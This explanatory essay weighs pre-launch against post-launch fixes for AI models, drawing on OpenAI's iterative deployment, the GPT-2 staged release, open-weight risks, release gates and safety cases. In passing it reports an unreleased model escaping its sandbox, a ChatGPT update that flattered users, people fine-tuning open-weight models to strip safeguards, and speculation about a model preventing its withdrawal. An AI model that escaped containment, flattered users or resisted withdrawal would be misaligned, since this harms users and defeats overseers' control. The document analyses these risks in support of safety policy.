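# Fixing AI Safety Problems Before or After Launch: What Large and Small Developers Owe

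## How AI models are released and what makes a developer large

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that its developer has trained, using a very large number of examples, to write text, produce software, answer questions and do many other tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Most people use a model through a product such as ChatGPT, which is made by the American company OpenAI and runs on its GPT models.

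Some faults in AI models affect safety. A model may give an attacker real help, encourage someone in distress to harm themselves, or take an action on a computer that nobody wanted. Its developer can address the fault before the public can use the model, by retraining it, adding a filter or removing a feature (a pre-launch fix). Or the developer can release the model and repair it later, with a patch, a new filter, a restriction or a return to the earlier version (a post-launch fix). Developers commonly do both, but they disagree about which faults to fix before launch and which to fix after. The question is complicated because a launch is usually a series of steps, and some repairs get harder with each step.

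### One model, from training to download

Developers start building a model by collecting and cleaning a vast set of text, images and other material, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. At this point they can still leave out dangerous material. They then pre-train the model, which picks up general knowledge from the data over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers avoid repeating pre-training without good reason.

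Mistakes made at this stage also last longest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that its data filtering failed, and may then have to start again. It can at least stop a run partway. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it.

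Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for better ones, and runs tests between rounds. At this stage the developer can still easily change the model's tone, what it refuses, and how well it follows instructions, at far less than the cost of a new base model.

Developers often give a finished model to their own staff before releasing it. Anthropic's engineers used its newest models for large software migrations before the public release in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, treats internal use as a separate stage between research, when the company confines models to sandboxes, and external deployment. During internal use, OpenAI monitors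 models closely and tests their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developer intends. A developer can still retrain, postpone or drop a model at this stage without customers noticing, but a model with access to company systems can already do damage there.

Formal testing overlaps with staff use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then tested updates to ChatGPT. It ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced employees spent long sessions talking with the model. Safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users, could block the launch. For frontier models, people inside and outside the company also tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a later pilot in which four outside research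 groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

Test results can still change both the model and its release date. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards before releasing models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testifying in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

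Next, a limited group gets access. In a staged release, the developer opens one model to wider groups in steps and can stop the release or repair the model between them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's version, which may move from internal testing to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users. Google may also add countries and languages in phases and run extra tests before under-18s can use the product. Limited access can also be permanent. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer that finds a fault during limited access can withdraw the model from a few thousand people instead of many millions.

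At general access, anyone can use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. The model still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change the filters, the features, the list of permitted users, or the model itself. Customers will get the new version the next time they connect, but the developer cannot take back an answer that somebody has already acted on.

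Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download and run this open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall or patch the copies. Casper and colleagues suggest a period of partial access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

Outsiders can check only part of this sequence. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that 7 disclosed the stages of their model's release, leaving the public without an adequate account from the other 6. Seven disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which they consider a risk unacceptable, in need of extra checks, or low enough for normal use. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI were among those that did not. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 (AI21 Labs,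 Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only 3 published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. A developer that doesn't disclose its release process may still have a careful one. Six of the 13 companies submitted no report, so the researchers relied on public documents for them.

### The kinds of fix and how long they take

| Fix | What it changes | Rough time | Possible after launch? |
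|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | What the model knows | Weeks or months, plus testing | Yes, as a replacement model |
| Further post-training | How the model behaves | Weeks to a few months (estimate) | Yes |
| New standing instructions | How the model behaves, less deeply | Hours | Yes |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Which requests and answers get through | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained filter (estimate) | Yes |
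| Removed feature | What the product can do, such as browse the web | Hours (estimate) | Yes |
| Account limits | Who can use the model, and how much | Minutes to hours (estimate) | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | The whole model | About a day | Yes, if an acceptable earlier version exists |

The last column applies only when the developer hosts the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make them switch to it.

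The best-documented timings come from the episode behind OpenAI's 2025 account, in which an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and watched the early signals for two days. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Noticing the problem took longer than restoring the old model, but a table of repair times leaves out that delay because it counts only from when somebody realises there is something to repair.

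Retraining is slower. OpenAI released five major retrained updates to the same model in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Those updates mostly concerned personality and helpfulness, so this pace reflects how often the company chose to retrain, and a determined effort to fix a safety problem might be faster.

The estimates for filters, features and accounts follow from how these controls work. A developer can block an account or switch off a feature by changing settings on its own servers. A trained filter is itself a small model and needs separate tests, because one that blocks too much will drive away legitimate users. Developers have added filters to models already in public use. Harvey reported in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back in July 2026 with new guardrails and limited access.

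Most of the quick repairs leave the model itself unchanged. A filter may block dangerous information in a model's output, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a user who gets around the filter can still reach it. Returning to the earlier version does replace the model, but it doesn't fix a fault that both versions share, and a company's first model has no earlier version to return to.

### Four measures of size, and reputation

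People who argue about what "large" developers owe often have different things in mind.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and several laws set thresholds based on it. It is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one case, fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly cost about $10,000, though the cost of the underlying pre-training is unknown.

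It also matters which operations one counts. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM and the business-software company Writer were the only 2 of the 13 developers to disclose their training compute, and the developers whose models probably used the most compute were among the most secretive.

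**Revenue**, the money a developer earns, roughly indicates how many testers and safety engineers it can pay. But investors can fund a developer through years of losses, so one with modest sales may still have a lot to spend. Labels such as "start-up" reveal little about a developer's resources. Wan and colleagues class OpenAI as a start-up because its business depends almost entirely on its models, but in the same work they call it the world's most valuable private company.

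The **number of users** indicates how many people a fault can reach, but it is hard to establish. None of the 13 developers gave detailed statistics on the use of its flagship model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed that they lack key information about what happens after they supply their models to customers.

**Capability** is what a model can do, including when someone misuses it. Developers measure it with tests and may set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI treats capability and compute separately.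 Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework, which it applied to Astra, does not.

Developers also differ in reputational exposure, meaning how much trust, custom and market value they stand to lose if a model fails in public. Exposure often grows with size, but a small firm with a famous product can have a lot of it, and a large supplier that few people have heard of can have little. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of their ranking. They suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek an excellent one, though this is a conjecture based on only five companies.

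### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how far these properties can come apart.

Harrow is a rich laboratory that trains frontier models from scratch and sells them to the public, banks and governments. Tern has 40 employees. It cheaply post-trained somebody else's open-weight model to find flaws in software, and it nearly matches Harrow at that one task. Marmot has 25 employees and does not train its own model. It makes a chat companion that is very popular with teenagers and sends every message to Harrow's model through the API.

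| | Harrow | Tern | Marmot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very high | Low | None of its own |
| Annual revenue | $8 billion | $3 million | $15 million |
| Users | 200 million | 2,000 | 30 million |
| Capability | Frontier | Near the frontier in one dangerous field | Whatever Harrow's model can do, within the app |
| Reputational exposure | High | Low | High for its size, but with little in total to lose |

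Only Harrow is large on every line. If size means users, Marmot is large as well; if it means capability, Tern is.

They also differ in what they can repair. Harrow can use every fix in the earlier table. Tern can retrain its model's behaviour but could not afford to rebuild the base, and if it publishes its own weights, it gives up most post-launch fixes as well. Marmot can rewrite its instructions, filter messages, remove features and close accounts. If the fault is in the model, Marmot must ask Harrow to fix it or find another supplier. Harrow may not know that so many of Marmot's users are fifteen.

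All three will ship products with faults. Which faults must a developer fix before launch, and which may it leave until the public is using the model? Do these requirements apply to every developer, or only to those with enough compute, money, users, capability or reputation at stake?

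## The case for releasing early and fixing problems in public

OpenAI has made the best-known case for leaving some faults until after launch. In a practice it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive models to the public and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The argument concerns the faults that remain after safety work before launch, and the company has never offered the practice as a substitute for testing. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

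OpenAI set out the argument in that post, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), and in an essay by its chief executive, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A laboratory cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use and abuse a model.
2. The failures of today's models are small enough to repair.
3. The next model will resemble this one, so lessons carry over.
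4. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and it adapts by using it.
5. A developer should therefore deal with the risks it can foresee, release the model to a gradually widening public, and repair what use reveals.

OpenAI states most of this argument explicitly, but it largely assumes that failures are small enough to repair. Much of the later criticism concerns that assumption.

### What each premise needs

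There is good evidence that developers fail to foresee how people will use their models. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company cited failures that its tests had missed as further support for iterative deployment, although these had appeared during limited internal use. Such surprises justify a public release only if public use reveals faults that further testing would have missed and the developer is able to see them. A company that cuts its testing short will also learn from its users, but it could have learned some of the same things through more testing.

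Fixing problems after release works only if the developer keeps control of the model, notices the fault, and can tolerate the harm done before the fix arrives. OpenAI (2024) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that it had offered GPT-3 through an API partly so that it could change who had access. As an example of the value of this control, it said that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if they had been running downloaded copies on their own machines. It was reasonable to assume that any harm from GPT-4 before a fix would be tolerable, because OpenAI had tested whether the model could help create biological threats and found that it added no significant risk. A developer has to check this assumption again for each new model.

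The premise that lessons carry over from one model to the next rests on a view of how AI will progress. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it concluded that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. That conclusion depends not only on steady progress but also on safety methods continuing to work as ability grows. OpenAI itself described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

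On adaptation, Altman says that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability". He wants society to develop defences that work against any new pathogen, and to use AI to secure widely used software before attackers exploit its flaws. This requires defenders to act, and gaps between releases that are long enough for them to do so. Giving defenders time can even be a reason to delay a release. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested that the developer of a dangerous model might warn infrastructure providers or limit access before a wide release, much as security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until someone has patched it.

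OpenAI also has a commercial reason to release models, and it has been open about this. When it launched the GPT-3 API, it wrote that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that the gradual view of AGI fits the company's commercial strategy too. These incentives don't make the premises false, but the company judging whether they hold for its next model earns money if it decides they do.

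### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

Both admirers and critics of iterative deployment cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable, while others contained odd errors, such as fires burning under water.

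OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters instead. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to give the field time to discuss the matter, and promised to return to it in six months.

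In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters, partly because it believed many others could already train something as capable. It called its approach "staged release", with stages based on model size rather than groups of users. It gave selected partners access to the two largest versions and published sample text from all four to help researchers work on detecting machine-written prose.

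OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Detection methods had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9%. These results made the company more cautious, but it still planned to publish the full model within months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind.

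OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Readers in a Cornell survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller version released in August, so the full release seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it. Although other organisations had released larger models since August, OpenAI completed its staged release to give the field a full example of one.

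In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe monitoring public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, during the nine-month staged release of GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and no sign of anyone building the tools. They could see far less of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring therefore provides fair evidence that amateurs did not quickly turn the model to harm, but not much evidence about anyone else. OpenAI also published the weights at every stage, so if a version had turned out to be dangerous, it could have held back the next one but not withdrawn the one already released.

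MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) shows that opinion was divided at the time. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group to which OpenAI belonged, called the release a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2, thought withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a helpful precedent.

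### The dispute of 2025

Six years later, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that, under this belief, developers could only practice for that moment, by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and believed that releasing models helps safety.

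Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him saying that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of this depended on expecting AGI to come in a leap.

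The documents mostly support Brundage. In 2019 OpenAI justified its decisions by citing misuse, the likelihood that others would copy the model, and the need for time to study it. In March 2024 it still gave much the same account as he does, saying that it had tried a staged release, observed no significant misuse, and gained the confidence to publish the weights. The one exception is Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field trying to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one. That does sound like rehearsal, but OpenAI could have been rehearsing for something that would arrive gradually.

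The quarrel matters because it bears on the burden of proof. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving towards a rule of releasing models unless people who wanted a delay had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". GPT-2's fairly harmless record can't show that such a rule is right, because OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how the model would turn out. It found out by releasing the smaller versions first.

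In an April 2026 essay, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He also committed OpenAI to being cautious when it is uncertain and relaxing its limits as evidence comes in, which fairly describes what the company did with GPT-2.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A fix after launch doesn't help someone the fault has already ruined, and some releases cannot be undone. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it would be strange for a developer with serious doubts about a model's safety to respond by deploying it. He finds this even stranger when the developer cannot withdraw the model, or when the model might become able to prevent its withdrawal.

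A leak can cut short even a carefully staged release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, and the company could no longer choose who had them.

OpenAI's main reply is to give up general access when the risk is too high. In 2025 it acknowledged that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even when weighed against its benefits. It would then probably test the model in secure settings. It might deploy the model only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. This is a serious answer if the company recognises the danger in time, but it gives up part of the case for early release. One of the main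 things the company hoped to learn from the public was how people abuse its models, and it will learn rather little about that from users it trusts not to abuse them.

OpenAI also relies on layers of protection, such as safety training, monitoring and information security, so that several have to fail before anyone comes to harm. Mowshowitz accepts that this helps against much ordinary misuse, but doubts that it will help as much against a very capable model working against its developer, because the skills that defeat one layer would mostly defeat the others. He would count four extra layers as perhaps one extra chance to prevent harm. This is conjecture about future systems, and neither he nor OpenAI has measurements of them.

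### A sudden jump in capability

Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are similar enough. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. Mowshowitz lists five OpenAI releases that felt to him like jumps: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1, and the research tool Deep Research.

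A defender can answer that the company released all five and no catastrophe followed. That's a reasonable point about those models, but it's a poor guide to a model that can do something none of them could. Even gradual progress can produce such a model. If each model is slightly better than the last at finding flaws in software, one of them will be the first that can break into a well-protected system unaided, and safeguards that were adequate for its predecessor may be far too weak. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached roughly that point in September 2026.

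Mowshowitz thought that iterative deployment, with proper precautions, was the right strategy for the models of early 2025, on the condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He would let a developer move much faster with models it hosts than with models whose weights it publishes. His position is closer to OpenAI's than the tone of the dispute suggests, and they differ mainly in how soon they expect the stopping point to come.

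He adds a drawback that OpenAI's argument leaves out. The launch of ChatGPT taught the company much about safety, but it also set off a rush of spending and competition across the industry. If developers get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, each release pushes other developers to release sooner, and society has less time to adapt than it was supposed to have.

### People who never agreed

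Even if iterative deployment makes later models safer, the current model's faults harm the people who encounter them. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, makes this objection in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it for general use, and it tests the medicine on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wants AI companies to do the same. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

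A developer that watches how people use its model can and does repair it, so Mizrahi overstates his case when he writes that repeatedly releasing faulty products does nothing to address their faults. His comparison with medicines also lends OpenAI some support. Drug companies keep studying medicines after approval because use by more people over a longer period reveals effects that the earlier trials missed. It is also harder to say when a trial of a general-purpose model would be complete, because people can ask it for almost anything, while a medicine has a stated use.

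The objection about consent remains, because it doesn't depend on whether the method works. OpenAI comes closest to answering it in its 2023 post, which says that everyone AI affects should have a significant say in how it develops, and that people can discuss this more effectively once they have used it. But having a say in the future of AI is different from agreeing to bear a particular risk today. The teenagers who use the imaginary Marmot's chat companion probably don't realize that they are helping to find its faults. Someone who receives a convincing phishing email hasn't agreed to anything, and may never have used the model that wrote it.

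The strength of the case for finding faults through public use depends on how much harm they could do. Few people would demand rigorous testing before launch to find out whether a chatbot gives dull answers. But the chance to learn from a fault is a much weaker defence for releasing early if that fault could contribute to a suicide. If the developer can foresee such a fault, it also can't defend an early release by arguing that laboratory testing misses some problems.

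### The narrower position of 2026

OpenAI had set conditions on iterative deployment well before 2026. In its 2024 comment, it described its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most severe risks. Under this policy, it would not deploy a model whose risk it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". OpenAI also thought developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk. It did not expect this of developers of much cheaper models, because it considered those models far less likely to be dangerous and the assessment might take up a substantial part of the budget.

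The gate is for extreme cases. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that flatters its users or gives bad advice to someone in distress can do real harm without coming near that level. OpenAI has other safeguards for such faults, but iterative deployment leaves the most room to discover faults of this kind in public.

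During 2026 Altman put more emphasis on resolving serious safety problems before going further. In April he wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to sufficiently solve serious problems before continuing. By September, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he was saying that OpenAI had to be prepared to hold back its strongest models, or to slow or halt work on them, until it had a convincing safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that this shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

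On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

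For the most powerful models, OpenAI now accepts something close to the burden of proof that Brundage wanted: the developer has to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. OpenAI still defends learning in public for the rest. This position is stronger than the one the critics attacked because it no longer depends on every failure being repairable. But it does depend on the developer identifying, before launch, which models require that proof. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment began with the claim that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that limit also applies to identifying these models.

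## The case for fixing problems before launch

People who want developers to fix more before launch agree that developers cannot foresee every problem in the laboratory. But they argue that if a developer can't be sure how its model will fail, it should first rule out the failures it could never put right.

Fixing a model after launch cannot undo some kinds of harm. Suppose an attacker uses Harrow's model to steal a hospital's patient records. Harrow can close the attacker's account and add a filter the same afternoon, which may protect the next hospital, but the attacker still has the records.

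Fixing problems before launch also answers the objection about consent, because staff and paid testers have agreed to handle an unfinished model. Someone reads their reports promptly, whereas if Marmot's companion starts encouraging a teenager to stop eating after it has launched, Marmot may not hear about it for weeks.

A launch also makes it harder for the developer to change its mind. Withdrawing a model that customers have built on does them more harm than delaying one they were hoping for. If Harrow withdraws its model, Marmot's app stops working for 30 million people, and Harrow's safety staff have to argue for giving up revenue the company already earns. Anthropic faced an easier choice in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models Anthropic's customers were already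 using stayed available. Developers sometimes withdraw a popular product, as OpenAI did with the flattering ChatGPT update, but OpenAI had an earlier version to offer instead.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Not every possible fault justifies delaying a launch, because people who would benefit from the model go without it in the meantime. A small calculation with invented numbers helps show which faults justify a delay.

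Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model contains a certain flaw. If the developer hosts the model, the flaw does 1 unit of harm before the developer fixes it. If the developer publishes the weights, the flaw does 100 units of harm, because people keep using the faulty copies. Delaying the launch long enough to find and remove the flaw does 0.5 units of harm.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
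|---|---|---|
| Chance of the flaw | 5% | 5% |
| Harm if the flaw is there | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | 0.05 | 5 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net effect of delaying | Loses 0.45 | Gains 4.5 |

The delay is worthwhile only for the open-weight model, even though the flaw is equally likely in both. Waiting makes sense if the flaw is more than 50% likely in the hosted model, or more than 0.5% likely in the open-weight one. Even if the delay gives the developer only a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw, it prevents 1 unit of expected harm in the open-weight model, which is twice the loss from the delay.

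Hosting a model doesn't always justify launching it early, though. The example assumes that the developer notices the flaw soon and that little harm happens in the meantime. If the flaw could do more than 10 units of harm before the fix arrived, the developer should delay the hosted model too. A flaw in a model that can break into well-protected computer systems may well be able to do that much harm.

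### Weights that nobody can recall

Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reversed the ChatGPT update but could not take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that the company had postponed its open-weight launch a second time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that Altman could not say how long this would take.

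Copies of an open-weight model last, and anyone who has one can switch off the filters supplied with it or fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A pre-launch fix for an open-weight model therefore has to withstand people who are trying to undo it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. A flaw in a popular base model spreads into the products built on it, and each product's maker must then decide whether to install the corrected version. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models itself. They conclude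 that developers should take extra precautions at a lower capability level for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Tse and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. Open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals and governments keep sensitive data on their own machines, and stop a few rich companies from controlling the technology. Tse and colleagues also say that the largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and modify, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of a model.

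A developer can get some of both benefits by hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights, as Casper and colleagues suggest. If hosted use would reveal the flaw in the example four times out of five, expected harm falls from 5 units to about 1.05. Of that, 0.05 comes from the hosted period and 1 from the cases in which the flaw goes unnoticed before publication. The hosted period will reveal less about faults that appear only after somebody has modified the model.

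### How a release gate works

A developer that accepts this reasoning still has to decide, for each model, whether it has done enough. Several leading developers use a release gate, a set of conditions that a model must meet before launch. OpenAI set out its rules in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the reports that go with them. In order, the steps are:

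1. OpenAI sets a capability threshold in advance. It has two, High and Critical.
2. It tests the new model against the threshold and writes up the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards and checks that they work, which it records in a Safeguards Report. A model at High needs them before release. A model at Critical needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.
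4. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports, judges how much risk remains, and makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Setting the threshold first matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find its abilities acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other commitments that many developers make, such as halting development if a dangerous ability appears before they have safeguards for it, and testing in a way that does not underestimate the model. If Harrow tests its model without the software tools that a real attacker would use, it may get a reassuring result that is poor evidence of safety.

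The fourth step is the hardest to specify. OpenAI's earlier rule required safeguards to reduce the risk to "Medium". Its 2025 framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the judgment of the company's employees. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also rely on internal bodies for such decisions, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, although Anthropic's plan sends high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

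A gate also protects only against dangers that somebody thought to include. In established risk management, an organisation usually decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious it is, and then reduces the risk until it is acceptable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that practice in frontier AI does not fully follow this model, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

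### What a safety case adds

A developer can pass a gate just by running the tests, adding the filters and recording the scores. A safety case requires it to explain why those results make the release safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the developer must be able to defend the argument, and that the argument covers only a particular setting.

Harrow's safety case might start with the claim that it can sell its model to the public without giving novice attackers serious help in breaking into hospitals. Harrow would support this with narrower claims, for example that the model refuses nearly all such requests and a separate filter catches most of the rest. It would then give evidence for each claim and state its assumptions.

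Suppose that one dangerous request in ten gets past the model's refusals, and one in ten gets past the filter. If the two fail independently, only one request in a hundred gets past both. But if the same trick fools both, one in ten still does. Harrow could not tell which is true from two good test scores. A written argument requires Harrow to state which assumption it rests on, and a reviewer can then ask for evidence.

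Safety cases have moved from research papers into company policy within about two years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute publication, that safety cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but listed open questions about how to write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which the developer rewards a model for good results, so this check would come well before launch.

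OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. So a safety case for a frontier model can expose a bad argument for release, but it can't yet provide as much assurance as one for an aircraft.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example of a gate in use. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It increased its testing of the safeguards without waiting for certainty. This was sensible, because a developer that waits for proof of danger may get that proof too late.

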